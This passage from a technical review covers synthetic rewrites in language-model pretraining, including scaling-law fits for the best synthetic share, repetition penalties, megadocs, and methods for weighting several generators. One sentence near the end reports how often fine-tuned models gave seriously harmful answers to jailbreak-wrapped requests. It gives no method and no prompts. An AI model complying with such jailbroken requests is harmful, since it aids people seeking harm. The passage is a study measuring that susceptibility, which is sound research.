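The amount of data the best mixture saves is uncertain. According to the main fit, a model trained on human text alone at this budget would need 5 times as many tokens to match the mixture. A second fit, to a larger set of runs, gives 12 times, with a 95% interval from 6 to 45. Small errors in the curves cause large errors in this ratio, as with Kang and colleagues' speed-ups, so the measured difference of 0.078 BPB is a safer guide to the mixture's advantage.

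### How the target and the human corpus change the best share

The Paloma score is an average over 16 sources, and the gain from rewrites is uneven across them. A third of the improvement at r = 0.32 comes from one source, a collection of code in 100 programming languages, where the loss falls from 1.106 to 0.694 BPB. Another 43% comes from five social-media sources. The loss on English text from C4, a filtered web corpus, is practically unchanged.

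When Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to each source separately, the long-run best share of rewrites was about 0.89 for programming languages and zero for C4, RefinedWeb (another web corpus) and Wikipedia. The zeros are probably not exact, because at 22 billion parameters the mixture with 32% rewrites slightly beat human text alone on RefinedWeb (by 0.007 BPB) and Wikipedia (by 0.010 BPB).

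FineWeb-Edu consists of selected educational pages, which helps explain this pattern. Roberts and colleagues found almost no lines of code in a sample of 6,000 of its documents, while 0.8% of the lines in tutorial-style rewrites were code. Even this little code may help a model whose other training data contains hardly any, and the generator had been trained on large code and mathematics collections. Rewrites can add much less on text that resembles FineWeb-Edu.

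The long-run best share is 0.33 for Paloma as a whole, 0.77 for question answering, and 1.0 for mathematics and code. These figures are also averages, and within question answering the best share is at least 0.82 for MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, but below 0.1 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a description. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, average scores on 12 benchmarks peaked at a synthetic share of 0.6 to 0.8, which is also well above Paloma's 0.33.

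Among the 22-billion-parameter models, adding 32% rewrites cut the question-answering loss by 0.031 BPB but raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The fit is misleading for TheoremQA, a set of questions about mathematical theorems. It puts the long-run optimum at a rewritten share of 1.0, yet the loss rose from 2.794 BPB with human text alone to 3.140 with an even mixture.

The best share depends on the human corpus as much as on the target. Roberts and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with DCLM, a web corpus selected by a different filter. In all 77 comparisons, models trained on DCLM alone had a lower Paloma loss than matching models trained on FineWeb-Edu. With this stronger corpus, the fitted best share fell to about 0.08, and the gain from rewrites fell from 0.0825 to 0.006 BPB. That drop is large, although the runs were small, with at most 669 million parameters.

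The 33% found here therefore seems to agree with Kang and colleagues' 30% partly by chance. The two groups used different human corpora, generators and test texts, and replacing just one of these cut the best share by three quarters. The DCLM result also supports the earlier suspicion that much of the benefit of rewriting comes from repairing a poor match between the human corpus and the test text.

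### When human text is limited

In a second set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and trained their own generators instead of using an outside one. For each of four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a generator of the same size with one pass through those tokens. A model trained this way does not follow instructions, so they fine-tuned it on 7 million tokens of rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. The generator then produced as many different rewrites of the human text as each run needed.

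They measured compute in passes. A budget of W is enough to train the model on the human text W times with no rewriting. Because the generator and the trained model are the same size, the total of 6ND + 4NrD must equal 6NTW, which gives

D = 3TW/(3 + 2r)

For the model with 3 billion parameters, the best of the six shares tested rose from 0.13 at W = 3 to 0.71 at W = 24. Compute grew eightfold, but the number of passes over the human text only doubled, from 2.4 to 4.7. Nearly all the additional compute went into generating new rewrites and training on them.

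Repetition explains most of this rise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 16 passes over the same text. An earlier formula, by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), had treated repeated tokens as worth less and less but never harmful. Lovelace and colleagues found that the loss eventually rises, and they described this with an extra term:

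penalty = P · (passes after the first) · N/T

Repeated tokens still count towards D, so they reduce the ordinary data term. But each extra pass also makes the model memorise particular documents, and large models trained on little text memorise fastest. Among runs with repeated text, this one-parameter penalty accounted for 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the earlier formula.

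Roberts and colleagues fitted each model size separately, so N/T is constant and becomes part of P. They then added a factor for the rewrites:

F = P · (1 − r)^s · (passes over the human text − 1)

The penalty is zero up to the first full pass. The factor (1 − r)^s makes each repetition less harmful when the human text is mixed with rewrites. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the fit gave P = 0.0174 and s = 2.08. The next table shows what these values imply at W = 24, along with the measured losses.

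| Share r | Training tokens | Passes over human text | Penalty (BPB) | Measured Paloma loss (BPB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 billion | 24 | 0.40 | 1.512 |
| 0.47 | 91 billion | 9.7 | 0.04 | 1.178 |
| 0.71 | 81 billion | 4.7 | 0.005 | 1.165 |

The fitted floor for this model is lowest at a synthetic share of about 5%. The small generator's rewrites are evidently a poor substitute for fresh human text, and they are worth using in quantity only because the alternative is repeating the same 5 billion tokens many times.

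The comparison with 24 full passes puts human-only training at a disadvantage, since a developer could stop earlier. Roberts and colleagues therefore also compared the best saved checkpoint of each run. This lowered the human-only loss at W = 24 from 1.512 to 1.241 BPB, better than training on rewrites alone (1.264) but still clearly worse than the mixture with 71% rewrites. On question answering, human text alone was best for the 3-billion-parameter model up to W = 6, and for the smallest model at all but one budget.

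Stronger regularisation might close more of the gap. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero, to ten times the usual value cut P by about 70%. Roberts and colleagues tuned their training settings on a small model that saw 2.5 billion tokens, and those settings may work poorly on repeated text. Roberts's team did not compare rewrites with a human-only run tuned for many passes over the same text.

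The form of the penalty is also unsettled. Removing the penalty made the fit's typical error 1.8 to 3.4 times as large, so some such term is necessary. A more detailed version, in which each new pass does more harm than the last, fitted these runs no better when its exponent was fitted freely and worse when the exponent was fixed at Lovelace and colleagues' value. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), an extended form of the penalty gave better predictions for numbers of passes left out of the fit.

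### Models that surpass their generators

If a model learned only to imitate its generator, the generator's error would limit how much training on rewrites could help. The 22-billion-parameter model at r = 0.32 had a lower loss than SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, the version of the generator tuned to follow instructions, on 10 of the 16 Paloma sources. Its average loss was still slightly higher, at 0.983 BPB against 0.972. Training it took about a tenth of the compute used to train the generator.

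The rewrites explain only part of this result. The model trained on human text alone already beat the generator on six of those ten sources, probably because it had 13 times as many parameters. On the other four, the model trained on the mixture beat the generator by 0.002 to 0.008 BPB. Instruction tuning had also made the generator worse at predicting ordinary text. The mixture-trained model beat SmolLM2's base version, which had not been instruction-tuned, on only three sources, two of them drawn from Wikipedia.

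The result still shows that the generator's loss is not a strict limit. A rewrite takes much of its content from the source document, so the generator can restate facts it could not have predicted. The human text in the mixture also adds information. *BeyondWeb* (2025) offers similar evidence, since the benchmark scores of four generators did not predict how useful their rewrites were.

When human text is limited, it is less surprising that a model outperforms its generator, because the generator made only one pass through the text and the final model used more compute. The best human-only run of the same size is a better comparison, and mixtures with rewrites beat it at all four sizes. The generator had seen the same 5 billion tokens and only 7 million others, so its rewrites could add little outside knowledge.

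This probably doesn't contradict Bakshi and Chakraborty's proof that, under their conditions, a suitable estimator can do at least as well with the original human sample alone. Their proof concerns the best possible use of that sample, and repeated passes with standard settings probably fall far short of that. Varied wordings of the same content may help by making it harder for the model to memorise individual documents.

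The rewrites lowered the loss even though they were not always accurate. Roberts and colleagues print ten examples to illustrate the styles, not to measure accuracy. One, a mathematics exercise by the 1-billion-parameter generator, gives 62 × 5 as 252 and 258 − 258 as 48. Two language models acting as judges preferred the small generators' rewrites to SmolLM2's in only 28% to 39% of comparisons. A lower average loss on human text is weak evidence of whether a model has also learned such errors.

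A generator probably needs some minimum quality to be useful, but that minimum is hard to locate. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that rewrites by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were of no real use, whereas Roberts and colleagues gained from a generator with 550 million. Quality mattered more as the synthetic share grew. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model at W = 12, the loss at r = 1 was 0.069 BPB lower with rewrites by the 3-billion-parameter generator than with those by the smallest generator, but at r = 0.13 it was 0.011 BPB higher.

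### The accuracy of the forecasts

When Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs of up to 3×10^20 FLOPs, it predicted the Paloma losses of all four 22-billion-parameter models to within 1.4%. The error at r = 0.32 was 1.1%, or 0.011 BPB, which is twice the measured difference in loss between shares of 0.32 and 0.5. The formula still ranked the four models correctly because it overestimated all four losses by similar amounts. The parameter values given earlier come from a final fit that also included the 22-billion-parameter run at r = 0.32.

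Forecasts for other targets were much worse. At the predicted best allocation, loss exceeded the forecast by 4% on question answering, 14% on mathematics and 32% on code. Roberts and colleagues suggest this happened because they had tuned their training settings for Paloma and because code remained rare even in a corpus made entirely of rewrites. The long-run optimal share of 1.0 for mathematics and code is therefore extrapolated from curves that already predicted loss poorly at 10^22 FLOPs. The measurements do support a high share at that budget, since the model trained only on rewrites had the lowest average loss of the four models on both mathematics and code.

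With limited human text, the formula predicted losses well but tended to give too low a share of rewrites for the largest model. At W = 24, it gave a share of 0.47 for the 3-billion-parameter model, which led to a loss 1.14% higher than the best share, 0.71. A version without the factor (1 − r)^s fitted the data less well overall but gave the best tested share for every model size at both budgets held out of the fit. A formula with a lower average error therefore does not always give a better value of r.

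These optima apply to only four styles of rewrite, and style affects the loss. Using only FAQs gave a higher Paloma loss than using the other three styles at all ten shares tested, by 0.023 BPB on average, whereas using only tables gave a slightly lower loss than leaving tables out. Roberts and colleagues did not estimate a separate best share for each style.

The compute formula also leaves out training the generator. Training SmolLM2 took about 1.1×10^23 FLOPs, 11 times the budget of the largest run. Ignoring this is reasonable only because the model already exists and anyone can use it. For the generators trained on the 5 billion tokens, the missing compute equals one more pass through the human text. Including it would add a third to the budget at W = 3, where the best mixture contained few rewrites anyway, and 4% at W = 24.

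## Adding synthetic text when the supply of human text is fixed

A developer who has already trained on all the available human text can repeat it, have a model rewrite it, or have a model write new documents based on it. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) call the text from all three methods "derived" and ask how many fresh human tokens each derived token can replace.

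### The effectiveness of a derived token

Let T be the number of distinct human tokens and S the number of derived tokens. Qin and colleagues change only the data term of the basic scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(T + η·S)^β

The effectiveness η is 1 if a derived token is as good as a fresh human one and 0 if it is worthless. Write x for S/T. When the derived tokens are paraphrases and the model reads the human text once, the synthetic share r is x/(1 + x). The formula for η is

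η = (c/x) · (1 − e^(−x/c)), with c = K · (T/N)^ρ · N^σ

When x is small, η is close to 1. As x grows, η·x approaches c, so derived text is never worth more than c times the human corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues' earlier formula for repeated text is the special case in which c is constant.

To fit the formula, the researchers trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion human tokens from Dolma-3, a pretraining corpus. They either repeated the human text or added up to 16 paraphrases of each document, written by SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. They measured loss on held-out Dolma-3 documents, so the human training text and the test text came from the same corpus. They did not count the compute used for paraphrasing.

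For repetition, the fit gave ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. For paraphrases, it gave ln K = 30.50, ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30. The table shows the resulting values of c at 20 human tokens per parameter, a common guideline for training with plentiful data. The last two rows are extrapolations.

| Parameters | Ceiling c, repetition | Ceiling c, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 13.6 | 35 |
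| 100 million | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| 3 billion | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Paraphrases help the smallest models more than repetition does, but their benefit shrinks much faster as models grow. For a model with 7 billion parameters, unlimited paraphrases of a 140-billion-token corpus would help only as much as about 4 billion fresh tokens.

For example, a model with 600 million parameters, trained on 12 billion human tokens and 36 billion derived tokens, has x = 3. The value of η is then (4.0/3) · (1 − e^(−3/4.0)), or 0.70, for repetition and 0.24 for paraphrases.

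| Training text | Equivalent in fresh tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion human tokens, read once | 12 billion | 2.71 |
| With 36 billion tokens of paraphrases | 20.5 billion | 2.56 |
| With 36 billion repeated tokens | 37.3 billion | 2.44 |
| With 36 billion fresh human tokens | 48 billion | 2.40 |

Under the same formula, endless repetition would lower this model's loss to 2.36, and unlimited fresh text would lower it to 2.02. Training is compute-bound between 2.71 and 2.36, because more passes over the same text still help. It is data-bound between 2.36 and 2.02, where only more human text helps, and model-bound at 2.02, where only a larger model can reduce the loss further.

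The decline with model size in the first table occurs because the corpus grows along with the model, at 20 tokens per parameter. When c is written as K · T^ρ · N^(σ − ρ), the exponent on N gives the effect of model size for a fixed corpus. This exponent is 0.01 for repetition and 0.22 for paraphrases, so by this fit a larger model benefits at least as much as a smaller one from text derived from a given corpus.

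The paraphrase formula also fails for small corpora. For the 600-million-parameter model, it implies that with unlimited paraphrases, 1.2 billion human tokens are worth 30 billion fresh tokens, but 12 billion human tokens are worth only 21 billion. The larger corpus can't be worth less, since a developer could use only a tenth of it. The smaller corpus has a ceiling of 24, above the 16 paraphrases per document that the researchers generated.

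The fit is also sensitive to which runs are included. Dropping the 15 worst-fitting runs, all small, from the set of 356 raised β from 0.30 to 0.44.

### Measuring the value of repeated text directly

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured η without fitting a formula for it. They trained models of each size on different amounts of fresh text, then found the amount that gave the same loss as a run with repetition. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. After eight passes, the average repeated token was worth nothing at 5 training tokens per parameter and about 0.65 of a fresh token at 300.

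The value of repetition therefore rose with tokens per parameter, whereas Qin and colleagues found that it fell. The estimation method probably explains some of this difference. When Chai and Xiong inferred η from a law fitted to their own runs, they found no consistent trend. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte considerably changes the estimated amount of fresh text.

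They also found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare had a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Lovelace and colleagues' repetition penalty can reproduce this, but a formula with η between 0 and 1 cannot, because in it repeated text can at worst have no effect. Training settings may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Qin and colleagues used stronger weight decay in runs with more repetition, while Chai and Xiong kept the same settings.

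When every model trained on the same unique text, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion, but it barely changed when the unique text grew in proportion to the model. Repeating each part of the corpus several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the repeats out.

### Repeating scarce text inside a mixture

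These limits apply when the whole training set repeats. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs in which a small target corpus repeated but the plentiful text mixed with it did not. The models had 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, the target was 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German, and the rest was English. The best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20, compared with the usual guideline of about four for a corpus used alone.

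The number of passes is

(share of training tokens from the scarce corpus) × (total training tokens) ÷ (size of the scarce corpus)

With 50 million German tokens, the best German share at the end of training was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. Because the researchers trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter, both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German text. Overfitting also began after about the same number of passes, regardless of the share and corpus size. A recommended share is therefore of little use without the corpus size and training length.

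Sedova and colleagues attribute the higher tolerance to the fresh English text, which gives the model new material to learn from and makes the German harder to memorise. Their formula for the effective amount of data reflects this by having the contribution of German level off with repetition while that of English keeps growing. Larger models overfitted after fewer passes but still reached a lower loss on German at every training budget.

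Human text can serve as the scarce corpus and synthetic text as the plentiful one. In a trillion-token run, 20 passes over 5 billion human tokens would make up 10% of the training, and synthetic text the other 90%. But the plentiful text in these experiments was human-written and mostly unrelated to the target. Synthetic rewrites restate the human documents, so they may protect less well against memorisation.

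A developer who runs out of the best human text can also use human text of lower quality. When the researchers ranked web pages with a quality classifier, the top 1% contained 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, a model that repeated this text had a loss of 2.80 on the target. A model that instead used pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and so repeated each page much less often, had a loss of 2.33.

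### Rewrites that improve prediction of the original corpus

Kang and colleagues' rewrites may have helped mainly because their web text differed from the test text. That explanation doesn't apply to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, where rewrites lowered the loss even though the human training text and the test text both came from DCLM, the filtered web corpus.

The researchers had 164,000 documents, or about 200 million tokens. They trained models with 300 million parameters until further training stopped helping, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes. Training on human text alone gave a loss of 3.55 nats per token. They then had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each document up to 32 times as an encyclopedia article. The loss fell steadily as they added rewrites, and had nearly levelled off at 3.41 with 32 per document.

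To express the gain as an amount of human text, they used a scaling law for human-only training, 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23, with D in billions of tokens. A loss of 3.55 corresponds to about 345 million tokens and a loss of 3.41 to about 507 million. They report a ratio of 1.48, so reaching the lower loss without rewrites would take about 48% more human text. That gain is modest, given that the rewrites contain 18 times as many tokens as the originals. The ceiling for this model and corpus is about 300 times the corpus according to the formula of Qin and colleagues, which is far from where the gain levelled off in the experiment.

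The best mixing ratio was 0.75 for every number of rewrites. At this ratio, 75% of training tokens came from a pool that contained the rewrites and one copy of each original, and 25% came from the originals alone. Because the pool included originals, the synthetic share r was lower than 75%. Based on average document lengths, r was about 40% with two rewrites per document and 71% with 32.

The best number of passes through the originals-only stream also rose with the number of rewrites, from 4 with two rewrites to 16 with 32. Counting the copies in the other pool, the model trained with 32 rewrites read each original about 18 times, in line with the 15 to 20 passes that Sedova and colleagues found.

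Text from another distribution can lower the loss on the original one for at least three reasons:

- With 200 million human tokens, sampling error is large, so even a biased source can help, as in the mean-estimation example.
- A language model can usually tell rewrites from web pages, so the bias costs little, while what it learns about the subject and the language carries over.
- Llama had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so its rewrites could pass on outside knowledge.

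Outside knowledge from the generator probably doesn't fully explain why synthetic text helps, since a model can also benefit from training on its own rewrites. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on 1.3 million tokens of articles and then answered questions about them. Repeating the articles raised its accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on its own rewrites of them raised it by 16.6%.

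With two rewrites per human document, joined into longer documents, adding the originals to the training data still reduced the loss from 3.521 to 3.456.

The "megadocs" of the title are long documents made from several pieces of synthetic text about the same original. In one version, the researchers joined all the rewrites of a document and put the original at the end. They suspect this order works best because a model learns more from reconstructing a detailed page from looser versions than from summarising it. In another, they divided the original into sections and had Llama insert an explanation of how each section leads to the next.

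| Synthetic text, 32 pieces per document | Best mixing ratio | Approximate r | Human text saved, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewrites | 0.75 | 71% | 1.48 |
| Rewrites joined together | 0.90 | 85% | 1.64 |
| Inserted explanations | 0.90 | 82% | 1.80 |

The researchers allowed no ratio above 0.90, so the best ratio for megadocs may be higher. Models could train on either version of megadocs for five times as many steps as on separate rewrites without overfitting. With the settings that suited separate rewrites, megadocs still did better, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of pieces. The inserted explanations rely more on Llama's knowledge, so a developer without a strong generator might not get the same gain.

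### New documents from a generator trained on the same corpus

Rewriting usually depends on a model that someone else has trained on other data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, used no outside generator. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the human corpus in the usual way.
2. Find pairs of documents in the corpus that are close in meaning, by comparing numerical summaries of their content.
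3. Train the model further to write one document of each pair when given the other. This turns it into the generator.
4. Give the generator documents from the corpus, collect the new documents it writes, and train a new model on these together with the human text.

For example, a page on pruning apple trees might be paired with one on pruning pear trees. To predict the second page from the first, the generator has to learn what they have in common, such as when to prune and why. It can then write a different page on the same theme. The output is more varied than paraphrases because one document can be related to several others and the generator can sample many continuations.

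Yang and colleagues explain the gain in terms of such shared concepts. If d₁ and d₂ are two related documents and z is the concept behind both, the generator learns

p(d₂ | d₁) = Σ p(d₂ | z) · p(z | d₁), summed over possible concepts z

The model that predicts d₂ from d₁ is not given z, so it predicts well only if it infers z from d₁. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model how words relate within a document but makes little use of relations between documents. The new documents contain some of this unused information in a form that ordinary pretraining can learn from.

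In runs of up to a trillion tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters consistently did better with this method than with repeated human text alone. It also achieved a substantial part of the improvement that came from 20 times as much unique human text. In *Continually self-improving AI*, which used this method, the best synthetic share was 12.5% for the model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for the one with 6 billion, as noted earlier. These shares are much lower than the 71% in the megadoc experiment, where the generator was stronger than the model trained on its text and the human corpus was tiny.

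Free generation from a model trained on the same corpus seems to add less. In the megadoc experiments, such text improved a single model but not the averaged predictions of many separately trained models. The estimated limit for these averages was 3.32 with the freely generated text and 3.31 without it, whereas Llama's rewrites and megadocs lowered the limit by at least 0.12. Free generation may therefore provide only the improvement that a developer could get by averaging models.

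### Whether larger models still benefit

Qin and colleagues project that paraphrasing stops being effective for models with 7 billion parameters or more, but Roberts and colleagues found that 32% rewrites improved the Paloma loss of a 22-billion-parameter model by 0.078 BPB. Both groups used SmolLM2-1.7B with similar prompts, so the generator cannot explain the disagreement, and four differences in design matter more.

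Qin and colleagues added paraphrases to a fixed human corpus, whereas in the 22-billion-parameter runs, rewrites replaced fresh human text. Because η cannot exceed 1, the token-effectiveness formula implies that such a replacement never lowers the loss, whatever the model's size. The mixture contained about 52 billion human tokens and 24 billion rewritten tokens. By the formula, this mixture is equivalent to 60 billion fresh tokens, compared with 76 billion in the human-only run, so its loss should have been about 0.03 nats higher. It was lower. Replacement also lowered the loss for Kang and colleagues' much smaller models, so the conflict with the formula does not begin at 7 billion parameters.

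The disagreement probably arises mainly because the test text matched the human training text in one case but not the other. The formula's training and test documents both came from Dolma-3. The 22-billion-parameter runs used FineWeb-Edu as the human corpus but were tested on Paloma, which differs from it, and the rewrites helped mostly where FineWeb-Edu was weak. Adding parameters doesn't give a model information that the human corpus lacks, so a gain from filling those gaps need not shrink as the model grows.

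The projection for 7 billion parameters assumes that human text grows with the model. When the human corpus is fixed, the evidence suggests instead that larger models benefit more from synthetic text. In the megadoc experiments, adding synthetic text to the same 200 million human tokens reduced loss by at least 0.06 nats more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model than for the 300-million-parameter model. The larger model's settings were less thoroughly tuned, so its true gain may be greater. In *Continually self-improving AI*, the best synthetic share also rose with model size, unlike in Kang and colleagues' experiments, where fresh human text never ran out.

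Applying the formula to a model with 7 billion parameters means extrapolating to 12 times the size of the largest model used to fit it. When Qin and colleagues fitted the formula to their two smallest model sizes and predicted losses for models of up to 600 million parameters, the typical error was about 8%. In the worked example, 8% of the loss is 0.2, which is more than the whole predicted gain from paraphrasing.

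The projection could still be right for the case it describes, a large model with plenty of human text from the target distribution. The 22-billion-parameter runs do not test that case. A direct test would train models above 7 billion parameters on a fixed human corpus, compare paraphrases with well-tuned repetition, and measure loss on held-out documents from the same corpus.

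## Choosing and weighting several generators

Most experiments on synthetic text combine human text with the output of one generator, so a single number, r, describes the mixture. A developer can also use several generators, or one generator with several prompts. Suppose that source i has the distribution p_i and the weight w_i, and that the weights add up to 1. The training distribution is then

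p = Σ w_i · p_i

One of the sources can be the human corpus. The weights of the other sources then add up to w, the synthetic weight from the earlier sections.

### The weights closest to the target

The weights affect the KL divergence from the target only through log p, so the best weights give human-written target text the highest average log-probability. The developer can estimate this average from a held-out human sample without knowing p_T.

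Choosing the weights is a convex problem, because p is linear in the weights and −log is convex. A set of weights that no small change can improve is therefore optimal. Convexity also means that a mixture's divergence is at most the weighted average of its sources' divergences.

A simple procedure finds the weights. If a document x came from the mixture, the probability that source i wrote it is w_i · p_i(x)/p(x). The average of this probability over the held-out human documents becomes the new weight:

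w_i ← w_i × E_target[p_i(x)/p(x)]

The new weights still add up to 1. This method is called expectation-maximisation, and its updates provably never increase the divergence. Adding a small amount of text from another generator lowers the divergence if p_new(x)/p(x) averages more than 1 over the held-out sample.

Suppose there are only three types of document, and two generators produce them in the wrong proportions.

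| Distribution | News | Tutorials | Forum threads | KL divergence from the target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Generator A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | infinite |
| Generator B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.233 |
| Half A, half B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Adding A to B alone helps because the average of p_A/p_B over the target is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.15, which is above 1. A developer who ranked the generators separately would miss this and discard A, because it never writes a forum thread. If the mixture starts at 90% A, four updates lower A's weight to 0.73, 0.63, 0.57 and then 0.54, approaching 0.5, and cut the divergence from 0.219 to 0.002 nats.

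### What the example leaves out

The held-out sample can be small. When the sources can match the target, estimating the weights of k sources from n documents adds about (k − 1)/(2n) nats per document, or 0.005 nats here with 100 documents. Finite training samples are a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes a perfect learner and unlimited text from every source, whereas the human text may run out and have to be repeated.

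Generators can also have the same gaps. If B never produced forum threads either, the divergence would be infinite at every weighting of the two. Real generators are mostly trained on similar web text, and many are tuned in similar ways to be assistants, so some of their gaps probably coincide. Only a different kind of source, such as human text, can fill those shared gaps.

The update also needs p_i(x), the probability that source i produces document x. For rewrites, this is an average over every page the generator might have restated, which is impractical to compute. A developer could instead train a small language model on each source and use its probabilities. But in a document of 1,000 tokens, a difference of 0.1 nats per token makes one source e^100 times as likely as another. Nearly every held-out document is then assigned entirely to one source, and the update mostly just counts the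 documents that each source fits best.

For a perfect learner, the exact weights matter little, because halving a source's weight adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss on a whole document.

### Combining predictors instead of text

A developer who has a separate model for each source could combine the models' predictions instead of pooling the text. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) studies this problem for predictors that each have an error of at most ε on their own source. The target is a mixture of the sources in unknown proportions.

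The obvious method, averaging the predictions with fixed weights, can fail badly. Suppose source A contains only the question a, whose answer is 1, and source B contains only the question b, whose answer is 0. One predictor always answers 1 and the other always answers 0, so each is perfect on its own source. A weighted average with weight z on the first predictor answers z to both questions. Its error is 1 − z on a and z on b, so its average error on an even mixture of the two questions is 1/2 for every z.

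Mansour and colleagues instead let the weights depend on the input:

prediction(x) = Σ [w_i · p_i(x) / p(x)] · prediction_i(x)

Question a never occurs in source B, so this blend uses only the first predictor for it and makes no errors. If the weights equal the target's true proportions, the error is at most ε. Even when the proportions are unknown, a single set of weights keeps the error at most slightly above ε on every mixture. Equal weights guarantee only that the error is at most ε times the number of sources.

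The proof shows that good weights exist but doesn't give a practical way to find them. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) later supplied algorithms and extended the theory to cross-entropy loss. The guarantee of ε also requires a question to have the same correct answer in every source. This condition fits ordinary text poorly because text has many acceptable continuations.

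A language model trained on pooled text can learn this kind of blend by itself, because the preceding text usually shows which source to rely on. This is a reason to pool the generators' text rather than average separately trained models with fixed weights.

In *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2012), the same three researchers considered targets that no mixture of the sources matches. One of their bounds multiplies ε by the largest value of p_T(x)/p(x). In the three-document example, that factor is 2.5 for generator B alone and 1 for the even mixture. Their bounds use a family of divergences that includes KL, but with KL the bound rises to the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. A mixture can have a small KL divergence and still contain very little of some rare kind of text, and the predictors' errors may all be on that text.

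### One generator or four

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether variety among generators helps a model predict human text. They used Dolly-15k, a collection of questions and instructions with human-written answers, and set aside about 1,500 entries for testing. For the other 13,500, they created single-source sets of synthetic answers, all written by a Llama 3.1 model, and multi-source sets, in which that model and three others of similar size each wrote a quarter of the answers.

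They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on these sets and measured perplexity on the human-written test answers. "Small" generators had 7 to 10 billion parameters, "medium" ones had 70 to 123 billion, and the "large" group included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives mean perplexities with outliers removed.

| Fine-tuning answers | 8-billion model | 70-billion model |
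|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| One small generator | 11.04 | 6.88 |
| Four small generators | 6.88 | 5.11 |
| One medium generator | not tested | 5.86 |
| Four medium generators | not tested | 4.42 |
| One large generator | not tested | 5.71 |
| Four large generators | not tested | 4.86 |
| Human answers | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Training on answers from four generators gave lower error on human text than training on answers from one in all four comparisons. For the smaller model, using four generators closed about half of the gap in nats between one generator and human answers. When four generators were used, large ones did worse than medium ones, so a bigger generator was not reliably better.

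However, the single generator was always a Llama model, so the other sets differed in more than variety. Among the small generators, Llama's answers had the most repetitive wording. They were also longer than the average for the four, whereas human answers were much shorter than that average. The 8-billion-parameter model in the single-source test was also training on its own output. Because of convexity, a mixture should do at least as well as the average of its sources, so replacing three quarters of a poor generator's text with better text would help even if variety had no value. The researchers would have needed to fine-tune on text from each of the other generators alone to separate the effect of variety from the effect of better text. They acknowledge that they cannot isolate diversity from the other differences between the models.

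All the training answers were synthetic, so the experiment also does not show whether variety still matters when human text is part of the mixture. The number of generators affected harmful answers as well as perplexity. Given harmful requests with jailbreak instructions, the 70-billion-parameter model produced answers that another language model rated seriously harmful 51% of the time after fine-tuning on answers from four large generators, and 30% after fine-tuning on answers from one. With small generators, the rate was instead lower with four (40%) than with one (64%).

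### Prompts, generators and source pages

Pretraining studies have mostly compared generators one at a time. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, researchers mainly at Hugging Face trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and scored each model on 12 benchmarks. In the standard setup, half the tokens were web pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value, and half were rewrites of such pages by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model.

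The rewriting prompt had a large effect on the score. Selected web pages alone scored 11.82. Adding rewrites raised the score to 15.31 when they were written as mathematical word problems, 14.83 when they were tables, and 13.14 when they were in a Wikipedia-like style. A prompt that asked for the knowledge in each page gave 11.81, no better than the web pages alone.

The choice of generator also mattered, but the generator's size made little difference above about a billion parameters. In a test with a 6.2-billion-parameter model, rewrites by a Gemma model with 270 million parameters gave a score of 14.39. Gemma models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters all gave scores between 16.69 and 17.06, a range no wider than the variation between runs with different random seeds. However, one elaborate prompt, which asked the generator to plan before rewriting, worked better with 4 billion parameters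 than with 1 billion.

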